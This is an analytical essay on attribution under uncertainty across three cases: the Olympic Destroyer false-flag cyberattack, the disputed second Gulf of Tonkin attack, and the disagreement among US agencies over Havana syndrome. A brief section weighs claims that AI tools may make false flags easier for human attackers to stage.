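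At a conference on 8 March, the Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov claimed "100% confidence" that Lazarus was not responsible, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The header proves only that somebody copied one from Lazarus, and Lazarus could have copied its own to look framed. Kaspersky thought this double bluff unlikely, because it would have worked only if researchers were skilled enough to find the header and then recognize it as a copy, and because Lazarus had neither a motive nor a habit of working this way. Those are good reasons to think Lazarus was very probably not responsible, but not to be certain of it.

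Kaspersky has also given two accounts of how it identified the forgery. In its technical post, it claims it suspected a false flag from the beginning because the match seemed too good to be true. According to its press release, the researchers first tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then changed their minds because the motive was weak and they found inconsistencies at the Korean resort. If the press release is right, the forgery did deceive an expert team for a while, and evidence from outside the file exposed it.

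The researchers also noticed that the attackers had used the same internet services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as Fancy Bear or APT28, but they did not accuse Sofacy of the attack. *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (Axios, 2018) reports Kaspersky's warning that attackers who went to such lengths to frame North Korea might be framing Russia too. Some readers had reason to distrust this restraint, since Kaspersky is based in Moscow and the US government had barred its products from federal computers the year before. But anyone with a copy of the wiper could check the finding about the header without trusting Kaspersky. Kaspersky later named the attacker "Hades" instead of attributing the attack to a known group.

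### Why Talos named no one

Talos reviewed the same clues in late February and declined to name a culprit. It found evidence pointing to several groups, and most of it had an innocent explanation. Intelligence agencies might know more, but Talos thought they were the least likely to share it. Talos also worried that if a security company blamed the wrong party, a guilty government could quote the company to deny the attack.

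Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, was just as careful. It wrote on 14 February, in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), that overlaps with so many different groups might themselves be a sign of a false flag. The forgers fooled part of the industry for a time and had the most success with companies that published quickly. Kaspersky accused its own industry of being tempted to sacrifice accuracy to promote its business.

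### How governments reached Russia

While the companies were still arguing, anonymous American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that the GRU had carried out the hacking and used North Korean internet addresses to disguise it. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) repeated the claim on 25 February, sixteen days after the attack and eleven days before Kaspersky published its proof. The officials had an intelligence report that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February. But the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’ and tried to make it look like North* (2018) noted that security experts could not tell whether that access had led to the disruption.

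On 19 October 2020, the United States announced charges against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the officers deliberately imitated the malware of other hackers, including Lazarus. Britain blamed the same unit that day and said it had posed as Chinese as well as North Korean hackers. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) assesses with high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible.

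The indictment mostly describes what individual officers did and says little about resemblances between programs. On 28 November 2017, according to the prosecutors, one officer wrote an email that appeared to come from the International Olympic Committee, and his colleagues sent a version of it to 29 addresses at the Pyeongchang organisers. In the week of the attack, another officer set up email accounts using infrastructure also used in the Olympic Destroyer operation. Shortly after the malware struck, members of the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news about one of the Games' timekeeping partners. Two of the six had allegedly worked on both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, which would explain the resemblance that Kaspersky had played down.

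A forged header doesn't protect attackers against this kind of evidence. But the indictment doesn't reveal how investigators obtained most of it, so outsiders can't check it as they could check Kaspersky's work. No court has tested the evidence either. The US Department of Justice calls the charges "merely accusations" in its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), and thanks Talos and other companies for their help. Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

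The prosecutors describe the attack as revenge for the Olympic committee's 5 December 2017 ban on Russian athletes competing under their flag. That motive largely fits, but the prosecutors also say the officers began preparing about a month before the ban. The doping scandal had been running for years by then, so the officers may have expected the ban or had other grievances against the committee.

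### What the deception achieved

Britain took 32 months to publicly blame Russia for the attack on the Games. The forgery may have caused some of that delay. The British statement also lists when Britain blamed the GRU for the unit's other attacks, which provides a rough check.

| Attack | When it happened | When Britain blamed the GRU | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid (BlackEnergy) | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 |
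| Ukrainian power grid (Industroyer) | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 |
| BadRabbit ransomware | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 |
| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 |
| British defence laboratory | April 2018 | October 2018 | 6 |
| Georgian websites | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 |

Britain took even longer to attribute the two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, neither of which is known for forged evidence on the scale of the Olympic attack. Governments evidently wait for reasons unrelated to planted clues. In the Olympic case, the Korean organisers refused to say whether Russia was responsible, and an American official who was watching for a Russian attack on the closing ceremony called that threat "essentially a Korean problem". The forgeries therefore probably delayed attribution by no more than the four weeks between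 the attack and Kaspersky's proof.

The planted clues did not get North Korea punished either. The response to the Olympic attack was criminal charges and public condemnation. The EU had already sanctioned the unit over NotPetya, and Britain had joined the travel bans and asset freezes against its members. A more convincing forgery would probably have made little difference, because the American case didn't depend on the code. A country without its own signals intelligence, or an alliance that needed evidence it could show to every member, would have relied much more on the companies that disagreed.

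The attackers may have had a different aim, since they had administrator accounts and could have done far more damage than they did. Kaspersky suggests that they may have been testing a weapon, sending a signal to another government, or studying how researchers react to planted clues to make better ones later, but all of this is guesswork. If they did want to learn, they could see from the published analyses which mistakes had given them away.

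### A false name and a borrowed server

Attackers can mislead people without forging any code. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media pages. The claim was easy to believe because jihadist gunmen had attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris three months earlier. French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but by June investigators suspected the Russian group APT28. The French government did not publicly blame the GRU for the sabotage until April 2025. Since the false name misdirected suspicion for only about two months, the ten-year delay again suggests that governments wait for their own reasons.

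In October 2019, British and American agencies revealed that Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russia's FSB, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to spy on targets, many of them in the Middle East. The agencies thought that the Iranians almost certainly did not know. Turla may have cared more about the Iranians' access to victims than about framing them, but a victim who traced an intrusion to one of these servers and stopped investigating there would still have blamed Iran. Kaspersky's method of checking whether a clue fits the program would not have helped, because the tools and servers really did belong to Iranian hackers.

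### Whether AI makes imitation cheaper

The Olympic forgery took rare expertise, but security companies now warn that AI tools will let more attackers do such work. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, the head of RunSafe Security, argues that sophisticated false flags used to require considerable skill and resources, and that AI can help attackers imitate others' style, language and infrastructure. Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks thinks attribution may be getting slightly harder and may need new methods. Tim Chang of Thales points out that AI has also made defenders better at finding patterns in traffic.

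These opinions come from people who sell security products, and none includes measurements of how much time AI saves a forger or how often analysts blame the wrong group when AI has helped with the imitation. A proper test would compare how often analysts are fooled by imitations made with and without AI. Without such results, the claim that AI makes false flags easier to stage is plausible but unproven.

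Judging by the older cases, AI could plausibly help forgers most with clues that consist of text or code, such as the wording of a message or the style of a program, which are the clues private analysts depend on. It is harder to see how a better imitation would have hidden the GRU officers' accounts and logins from investigators, or given Turla control of an Iranian server. Analysts could also use AI to check every suspicious file in the way that exposed the forged Rich header, a job Kaspersky's researchers had to do by hand, feature by feature.

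Easily made imitations could do harm even if analysts learn to recognise them. With Olympic Destroyer, the suspicion of forgery also weakened the evidence for the genuine link to NotPetya. If anyone can imitate any group's code, analysts will have to discount resemblances in every case, including those where nobody has planted anything. Governments would then depend even more on intelligence that they can't show to allies or the public.

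## Acting on doubtful reports in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 4 August 1964 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the National Security Council that North Vietnamese boats had again attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Carl Rowan, the director of the US Information Agency, asked whether they knew this for a fact. According to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*, McNamara replied that only highly classified information confirmed it, and that the government could not use that information in public but would "know definitely in the morning". American aircraft bombed North Vietnam before morning in Washington. The attack almost certainly never happened. Sailors, analysts and officials had misread genuine signals, and nobody had forged any evidence.

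### The attack on 2 August

There had been a real attack two days earlier, when the destroyer Maddox was collecting signals intelligence along the North Vietnamese coast on a patrol commanded by Captain John Herrick. On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese commandos had fired on two islands in the area as part of a secret programme of raids that the United States planned and supplied. The patrol and the raids had separate commanders, but the North Vietnamese did not know that. The fullest account of what followed is Robert Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which he wrote in 2001 as a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications.

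At 11.44 a.m. on 2 August, by Hanyok's times, American listeners picked up a North Vietnamese message about firing torpedoes at an "enemy", and they warned the Maddox. Three torpedo boats appeared on its radar at about 2 p.m. The naval command in Haiphong sent an order, written two hours earlier, not to fight by day. Within minutes of that order, another base sent the target's position. The boats kept coming. At 3.05 p.m. the Maddox fired three warning shots, and a few minutes later it began firing at the boats. Jets from the carrier Ticonderoga soon joined in. The Americans damaged all three boats and killed at least four sailors. The Maddox was hit by one bullet.

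President Lyndon Johnson sent a protest but did not retaliate. No American had been hurt, and the conflicting orders suggested that Hanoi had lost control of its boats. McNamara later wrote that the attack might have been a miscalculation or a local commander's impulse. Washington knew that North Vietnam's navy had attacked, but not whether its government had intended it. McNamara also suggested a motive, telling Johnson the next day that the raids "undoubtedly led them to connect the two events", according to the call transcript in the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 3 August 1964*. Johnson announced that the patrols would continue with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. The commandos raided the coast again that night.

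### The night of 4 August

At 6.15 p.m. on 4 August, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned Herrick of a possible naval operation against his ships that night. He headed away from the coast and told his superiors that an attack was imminent. Hanyok's account of the next few hours, again in his local times, shows little agreement among the instruments or between them and the pilots overhead.

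| Time | What the destroyers reported | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 8.00 p.m. | Vessels 40 to 45 miles away | They never came closer than 27 miles, then faded |
| 9.08 p.m. | A contact 15 miles away, moving at 30 knots | Pilots sent to the spot saw no boats |
| 9.34 p.m. | A contact 9,800 yards from the Maddox, closing at nearly 40 knots | The Turner Joy tracked something with a different heading, distance and speed |
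| 9.37 p.m. | The contact turned away at 6,200 yards, apparently after firing a torpedo | North Vietnamese tactics called for firing within 1,000 yards, and the Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedo |
| 9.40 p.m. | The destroyers opened fire | Both targets soon vanished from the radar |
| 10.01 to 11.35 p.m. | Perhaps 13 boats and more than two dozen torpedoes | Pilots dropped flares and again found no boats |

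Most of the radar contacts lasted only a few sweeps. The torpedo noises came whenever a destroyer changed course, and Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers reflected off their rudders.

Within an hour after the shooting ended, Herrick reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning". He added that the Maddox had never positively identified a boat, and he suggested a thorough air search in the morning. He did not withdraw the claim of an attack, because he still believed in the ambush, but he cast doubt on nearly everything that followed it.

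### The hours in Washington

Officials were discussing retaliation before they had any firm report of an attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) records McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, talking about targets at 9.55 a.m. Washington time. The Department of Defense's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August* records a call at 10.04 in which a general at the Pentagon told the Pacific command about a flash report that the ships were under attack, and asked for ideas about where to hit back "if they do, in fact, make this attack".

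By about 2 p.m., Johnson had approved an air strike for that evening. At about the same time, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, called the Pentagon to pass on doubts about many of the contacts and torpedoes, citing freak weather, over-eager sonar operators and the lack of visual sightings.

An NSA translation then arrived in the middle of the afternoon, about two hours after the first news of Herrick's doubts. It appeared to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle, claiming two American planes and admitting the loss of two ships. Shortly before 5 p.m., McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the attack had taken place. They gave five reasons:

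- A searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy while automatic weapons fired on it.
- One of the destroyers had seen the lights of a boat's bridge.
- A North Vietnamese boat had fired at two American aircraft, according to an intercept.
- The North Vietnamese had "sacrificed" two boats, also according to an intercept.
- Admiral Sharp had decided that there had been an attack.

Johnson had already approved the strike before the translation arrived, but the translation kept Herrick's doubts from changing his mind. The bombers took off on the morning of 5 August, local time, nine or ten hours after those doubts reached Washington. Waiting for a proper daylight search would have delayed them by only hours.

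### How the intercepts came to describe a battle

Hanyok found that the Marines' warning was an interpretation. The intercepted message told two patrol boats and a torpedo boat, the T-333, to prepare for *hanh quan*, which can mean military operations, a long march or, at sea, a voyage. It named no target. Navy linguists in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling the T-333, which the Americans had damaged on 2 August. They gave it a lower priority, so they issued their version after the shooting had ended. According to Hanyok's timeline, just as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that a tug was towing the T-333 and another damaged boat back to port.

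This left no known boats to carry out the attack. NSA suggested that others had come from the base at Quang Khe. Hanyok calculated that they would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, far above their top speed. Those boats also didn't carry torpedoes.

NSA's afternoon translation combined two separate messages. Linguists in the Philippines read the first as saying that the North Vietnamese had shot at two planes and lost "two comrades", which fits the fighting on 2 August. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, probably flares that observers had seen from the coast. NSA's version changed the "two comrades" to two ships. Nobody has established why, because the original Vietnamese text is missing. Johnson apparently knew the phrase was ambiguous, since he recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him it meant either two boats or two men.

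According to Hanyok, the North Vietnamese logged the first message at 10.42 p.m., about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and well before they stopped, so it could hardly have described a finished battle. The translation did not draw attention to the timing, and officials who received it hours later took it for a report on that night's fighting.

This argument may be weaker than it looks. The Pentagon's call at 10.04 a.m. was at 9.04 p.m. in the time zone Hanyok uses, more than half an hour before he says the destroyers opened fire. If he has placed the whole engagement an hour too late, the message could have followed the last shots. But his evidence about the comrades, the merged messages and the tug does not depend on when the shooting began.

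The most persuasive evidence against an attack on 4 August is the lack of North Vietnamese communications about one. Listeners had intercepted tracking reports, orders and messages between boats and shore on 2 August, but nothing of the kind during the supposed battle on 4 August. On 6 August, a North Vietnamese summary of the recent fighting covered 2 August and the American air strikes of 5 August, but did not mention the night of 4 August. Embarrassment can't explain the omission, because North Vietnam had suffered heavy losses on both days the summary covered.

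Little of this reached the people who relied on NSA. The agency's official chronology of October 1964 included six of the 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack. It left out reports about the salvage work and about warnings to North Vietnamese boats to stay away from the Americans. According to an earlier summary, the intercepts proved the attack "irrefutably". Its evidence included the line "Khoai had met the enemy", which was rewritten from an order about what the T-333 must do *when* it met the enemy.

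Hanyok concluded that NSA staff had "deliberately skewed" these reports. In his view, they believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it. He did not accuse them of inventing intercepts, and he rejected the idea that they had given in to White House pressure.

### The case for good faith

Many of the sailors also believed there had been an attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Formerly Classified Documents Subsequent to 4 August 1964* include statements from men on the Turner Joy who described a torpedo wake, a searchlight and the outline of a boat. Herrick wrote that "certainly a PT boat action did take place", meaning a fight with torpedo boats. Commander Herbert Ogier, captain of the Maddox, had come to doubt that so many torpedoes could have missed, but he was now convinced the attacks were real. Vietnam Veterans for Factual History still defends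 that view, citing a message in which Herrick said he was certain the original ambush was genuine.

The men signed these statements on 7 August, two days after the bombing, when their superiors were looking for proof. The Turner Joy's captain offered to collect many more, but warned that they varied so much they would be "confusing rather than helpful". The statements are much better evidence that the crews were sincere than that there were any boats.

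Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, disputed parts of Hanyok's study but accepted, in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), that it made an "even more convincing" case that there was no second attack. The remaining argument is mostly about motives. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, argues that Johnson's aides welcomed a justification for the vote they wanted from Congress. They may have welcomed it and still believed the report. It is harder to argue that they acted in good faith when they presented the report as certain, since McNamara had heard Sharp's doubts and had told Rowan that they would know in the morning whether the attack had happened.

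### What Congress was told

On 7 August the House of Representatives passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution by 416 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2, with Wayne Morse and Ernest Gruening voting against it. Johnson signed it on 10 August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, it authorised him to use armed force to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Officials had drafted a similar resolution in June and put it aside until they had a better occasion.

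Senior officials told senators that the attacks were unprovoked and that the Navy neither took part in the South Vietnamese raids nor knew of them. They also claimed that the Maddox had been 30 miles from the coast on 2 August, when it had been 14 to 18 miles away, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Aftermath of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*. Yet McNamara had told Johnson that the raids explained the first attack, and CIA director John McCone told the National Security Council that North Vietnam was "reacting defensively" to them. Congress did not hear that Herrick had doubts or that the best evidence was a translation whose meaning experts disputed.

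North Vietnam has always denied the second attack, as HistoryNet recounts, but its denial carried little weight in Washington. The dispute became serious there only on 20 February 1968, when McNamara testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, William Fulbright, had steered the resolution through the Senate. McNamara called the signals intelligence "unimpeachable" and did not mention that another group of raiders had been heading up the coast during the supposed battle. The committee received material from NSA's selective chronology, but many senators remained unconvinced.

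Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, though American troops remained in Vietnam until 1973. NSA released Hanyok's study on 30 November 2005, 41 years after the incident. According to the National Security Archive, The New York Times had reported that NSA officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

### Why doubt did not stop the response

At each step from the intercept to the vote, somebody passed on a conclusion without the uncertainty behind it. The Marines interpreted an unclear order as a likely attack, and Herrick treated their interpretation as the enemy's plan. A linguist recalled that the analysts at NSA were unsure whether the message about the planes concerned that night's events. They decided that it did because they had intercepted it while the destroyers were reporting a battle, a choice Hanyok compares to tossing a coin. A low-confidence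 label might have let officials know how the analysts had decided. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, recalled instructions to give only the facts, "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence".

The evidence was also circular. The warning led the crews to expect an attack, their reports led the analysts to connect the message with that night, and officials then used the message to confirm the crews' reports. McNamara's five reasons therefore sounded stronger than they were. If five independent clues each had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would multiply the odds of an attack by 243. But two of his reasons came from one translation, and a third, Sharp's verdict, was a judgment about the same evidence. Counting the translation once and leaving out Sharp's verdict reduces the figure to 27, which still assumes that the warning did not influence the sightings.

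Johnson's response threshold was probably low as well. He was running for president against Barry Goldwater, a hawk who would have gained if Johnson had hesitated. McCone expected North Vietnam to react sharply to the bombing but not to decide to escalate the war, so a mistaken strike did not look very dangerous. Johnson also did not need any ally's consent, so no cautious ally could hold out for better evidence. The State Department's *U.S. Reaction To Events in the Gulf of Tonkin, August 1–10* shows that Washington told its representatives to call meetings of NATO and its Southeast Asian counterpart, SEATO, at 9.12 and 10.32 that night, to report the American position.

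Doubts about an attack can therefore prevent a response only if they reach someone who can stop it. In August 1964 most of those who voted on the resolution had not heard the doubts, which were held mostly by people without a vote. Agreement came quickly, and the division that followed years later damaged trust in the government more than it damaged the war's legal basis. The false report was only one cause of the war. Johnson's advisers already wanted the resolution, and he began sustained bombing only after an attack on an American base in February 1965.

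President Johnson did not always act on such reports. On 18 September 1964, the crews of two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but ordered a search first. Searchers found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate. The search may not have been the only reason, because Congress had already passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution he had sought.

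## Agencies that disagree about the cause of Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana began reporting a sudden piercing noise or a feeling of pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking. Nearly all investigators accept that these people were ill, but they still disagree about whether anyone attacked them. Responders have to find out who used a weapon if one caused the illness, but if the causes were ordinary illness, noisy surroundings and worry, a search for a culprit will either fail or end in a false accusation.

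### From one embassy to dozens of countries

Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania examined 21 of the people affected in Havana. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on security, summarised their results in *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018). Eighteen patients had lasting trouble with sleep, 18 had problems with their sight and 17 had difficulty thinking. Symptoms lasted more than three months in 20 of the 21. Sixteen had heard a high-pitched sound and two a low one. Of the three who had heard nothing, two had felt pressure or vibration.

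Reports soon came from elsewhere. Mark Lenzi, a security officer at the American consulate in Guangzhou, China, described a noise he heard in 2017, like a marble circling down a metal funnel, always above his son's crib at bedtime. By September 2021 there were around 200 possible cases beyond the original group, according to BuzzFeed News. CBS News' *What to know about Havana Syndrome and a device* put the total in January 2026 at more than 1,500, from dozens of countries and from Washington. The government calls them anomalous health incidents. Their growth is hard to interpret because in September 2021 the Defense Department asked its personnel worldwide to report suspected cases, which brings in more reports whether or not there are more attacks.

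### Crickets in the recordings

In 2018, the State Department asked JASON what could have produced the sounds. JASON had eight recordings and concentrated on two phone videos from one embassy employee. The noise filled much of the apartment and changed when the employee opened or closed the back door. A video call and the Wi-Fi worked normally during the noise. The phone recorded it at about the level the employee heard, which suggested a real sound in the room rather than an effect of microwaves on the head. After allowing for echoes, JASON matched the recordings to the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket. The New York Times (2019) described how two academic researchers reached the same conclusion by playing a cricket recording inside a house.

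The match is convincing, but it explains the recordings better than it explains the illness. JASON knew of only one case in which a recorded sound coincided with the onset of symptoms. James Lin, a biomedical engineer at the University of Illinois who favours the microwave theory, told BuzzFeed News that an ordinary recorder could not have captured a "microwave sound", and that the recordings therefore could not have come from real cases. JASON thought psychological effects might explain important parts of the illness, but it could not rule out that an adversary had introduced harmless noises to hide some other way of making people ill.

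In 2020 a National Academies of Sciences panel, also working for the State Department, called pulsed microwaves the "most plausible" cause. It relied partly on the Frey effect, in which microwave pulses make a person hear a sound that nobody else can hear. JASON had considered and dismissed the same effect in its earlier report to the department. That report was classified until BuzzFeed News obtained it in 2021. The Academies told the outlet that they had never received it, so their panel could not respond to its findings.

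### A possible weapon and no attacker

In January 2022 the CIA released interim findings that no adversary was running a sustained global campaign against American staff, though it was still investigating a subset of cases. Two weeks later, a panel of experts convened by the intelligence agencies reported after reading more than 1,000 classified documents and speaking to patients. According to ODNI's *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*, the panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the core features of the reports, that ultrasound could do so only at close range, and that psychological and social factors alone could not. An official told the Miami Herald that there was "some level of evidence of an existing device".

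The agencies had not asked the panel who was responsible, so these findings did not contradict each other, although many people thought they did. A weapon can be physically plausible even if nobody has used it. The panel also focused on cases with a sudden onset, a strong sense of direction and no known medical or environmental explanation. Any large collection of illnesses will include some that doctors cannot explain, so the existence of these cases is weak evidence of an attack, though their unusual combination of symptoms is better evidence.

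The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) reported what seven agencies thought about who or what was responsible. They had investigated hundreds of incidents, looking for suspicious people nearby and for patterns among the victims. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of an adversary. They found no credible evidence of a foreign weapon causing the illness. They also thought the early medical studies had misled them, because critics had found flaws in the methods and later data showed no consistent injury. The agencies concluded that the symptoms probably resulted from existing conditions, conventional illnesses and environmental factors.

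Five agencies judged it "very unlikely" that an adversary was responsible. Two said only "unlikely", with low confidence, and one of the seven pointed out that American intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities. Finding no evidence of an attack means less if the agencies were unlikely to detect one. Suppose two analysts both start at even odds that Russia attacked someone. One thinks the investigation had a 90 per cent chance of finding a real attack, and the other puts it at 30 per cent. When the investigation finds nothing, the first analyst's estimate falls to about 9 per cent and the second's to about 41. On ODNI's scale, the first estimate is "very unlikely" (5 to 20 per cent) and the second is "unlikely" (20 to 45), so the analysts would split as the agencies did even though they agree on what the investigation found.

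### Brain scans and Russian travel records

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2024. One compared brain scans of 81 people who had reported incidents with those of 48 similar people who had not, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other tested the hearing, balance, eyesight, thinking and blood of 86 people who had reported incidents and 30 who had not. Most results were similar in both groups, but the people who had reported incidents had more fatigue, depression, post-traumatic stress and trouble with balance. Doctors diagnosed 24 of them with functional neurological disorders, in which the nervous system works badly without visible damage.

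These were better comparisons than the Pennsylvania doctors could make in 2018, but they could not rule out an earlier injury. Half of the participants were scanned more than two months after the incident, and none had scans from before it. The NIH ended the research later in 2024 after an internal review found that some participants had been pressured to take part, though not by the NIH's own researchers. The pressure was a serious ethical failure and may have affected who took part, but it does not by itself make the measurements wrong.

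At the end of March 2024, The Insider, *60 Minutes* and *Der Spiegel* named Unit 29155 of the GRU as a suspect. Their reporters used travel and phone records to place members of the unit near some of the incidents, and found a document about a member's work on "non-lethal acoustic weapons". Two *60 Minutes* producers, Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, extended the case in a 2026 book. Business Standard's *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026), a reprinted New York Times review, calls their case for deliberate Russian attacks the strongest yet. Russia denies using energy weapons.

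The travel records would be much stronger evidence if investigators also knew how often the unit was nearby when nobody fell ill. Russian military intelligence officers are likely to visit cities with large American embassies whether or not they carry a weapon. Investigators might now be able to make this comparison. Biddle (2026) reported in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* that a government task force on the syndrome had hired Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking firm.

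In December 2024 a House intelligence subcommittee chaired by Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, concluded that a foreign adversary was increasingly likely to be behind some of the incidents. It accused the agencies of obstructing its inquiry. It published little of its evidence, so readers had to choose between its account of secret material and the agencies' account.

### Two agencies change their minds

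The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, published on 10 January 2025, showed that two of the seven agencies had changed their positions.

| Question | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a foreign actor cause incidents? | Five "very unlikely", two "unlikely" | Five "very unlikely"; one "roughly even chance" that a weapon harmed a small subset; one "unlikely" |
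| Could a foreign weapon cause such symptoms? | Five "very unlikely", two "unlikely" | Five "very unlikely", one "roughly even chance", one "likely" |

The two agencies had seen new reports that foreign research on directed energy was progressing. They had no new evidence about any particular incident. An official quoted in the Miami Herald said that everyone involved agreed on this, and that it was why the assessment used the phrase "small, undetermined subset". The agency that thought a suitable weapon was likely to exist judged with low confidence that there was a roughly even chance someone had used it.

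An intelligence official called the change "subtle", VOA reported, but the White House treated it as more important. Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said the update continued a "cover-up". The assessment had also listed ways it could be wrong. An adversary might have hidden its operation or made a scientific breakthrough, or a real injury might have gone unnoticed among more common symptoms. Another possibility in the assessment was that early, natural illnesses had inspired an adversary to build a device for harassment as part of a deception, in which case both sides would be partly right.

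### The device and the withdrawn assessments

In January 2026, CBS News reported that the Department of Homeland Security had secretly obtained a device in late 2024 and that the Pentagon was testing it. The device fits in a backpack, emits pulsed radio-frequency energy and contains Russian parts. Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, put its price at more than $10 million and noted it was not entirely Russian. Some investigators believe it can reproduce the victims' symptoms.

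The following month, reports emerged that a Norwegian scientist had built a microwave device and tried it on himself, hoping to disprove the weapon theory. He developed similar symptoms, according to NDTV's *Havana Syndrome Explained*. His scepticism makes it less likely that expectation caused his symptoms, but he was one person and knew when the device was on. A portable device that causes these symptoms would remove a major objection to the weapon theory. Investigators would still have to show that somebody took such a device to Havana eight years before the Americans bought one.

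In June 2026, shortly before leaving office, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. According to Lillis, her office accused the people who wrote them, in a memo, of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and using an unethical medical study. Her office also said they had limited intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence". If they did limit collection for that reason, the agencies' failure to find an attacker means much less than they claimed. But the withdrawal added no evidence against Russia, and it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow.

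The agencies may also find it harder to produce a new joint assessment. The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025 and had only begun to resume by late 2026, according to Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, which reposts a Reuters report. Meanwhile, Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom* says the journalist Catherine Herridge reported at least six new cases at the Walter Reed military hospital and a cluster at a secret research site in Virginia. The hospital had not commented.

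### Ordinary illness or a weapon

Those who favour ordinary causes can explain why the symptoms vary so much and why the vast majority of cases turned out to have other explanations. A frightened colleague who has heard about a secret weapon may notice a headache she would otherwise have ignored and blame it on a noise outside. An internal FBI report of 2019 raised the possibility of "social contagion". People affected in this way need not have lied or imagined their pain. William Burns, the CIA director under President Biden, expected to find that Russia was responsible but changed his mind as the inquiry went on, which is awkward for the theory of a cover-up.

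Supporters of the weapon theory focus on a smaller group, whose members felt a sudden pressure or sound from one direction and often worked on matters related to Russia. They argue that such a weapon leaves no bullet or chemical, and that examinations weeks or months later would miss a temporary injury. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a failure to find traces is then only weak evidence against it.

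Ordinary causes probably account for most of the 1,500 reports, but that does not settle what caused the remaining few. Someone who says "Havana syndrome was an attack" may be talking about a dozen people, while someone who denies it is talking about all of them. Since 2022, the evidence that a suitable weapon could exist has improved considerably, but the public evidence that anyone used one has improved much less.

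### Care, diplomacy and trust

Congress found a way to help the victims without settling the cause. The House passed the HAVANA Act by 427 votes to 0 in September 2021, and President Biden signed it the next month. It allows agencies to compensate staff for brain injuries without first proving that a foreign power caused them. PBS NewsHour's *Very unlikely foreign adversary caused Havana syndrome, U.S. intelligence says* (2023) reported that when the 2023 assessment angered victims, the government said its findings would not affect their care. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid affected personnel nearly $3 million and renamed its investigating team after "directed energy", according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Compensation was worth paying whether the cause was Russian or natural, but the team's new name suggests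 a particular cause.

In autumn 2017 the United States withdrew more than half of its embassy staff from Havana and expelled 15 Cuban diplomats. It accused Cuba of failing to protect Americans from an attack, but not of carrying one out. If the symptoms had ordinary causes, Washington punished Cuba for failing to prevent an attack that never happened. In 2021 Cuba's Academy of Sciences blamed mass psychology. That year a suspected incident in Hanoi delayed a visit by Vice President Kamala Harris.

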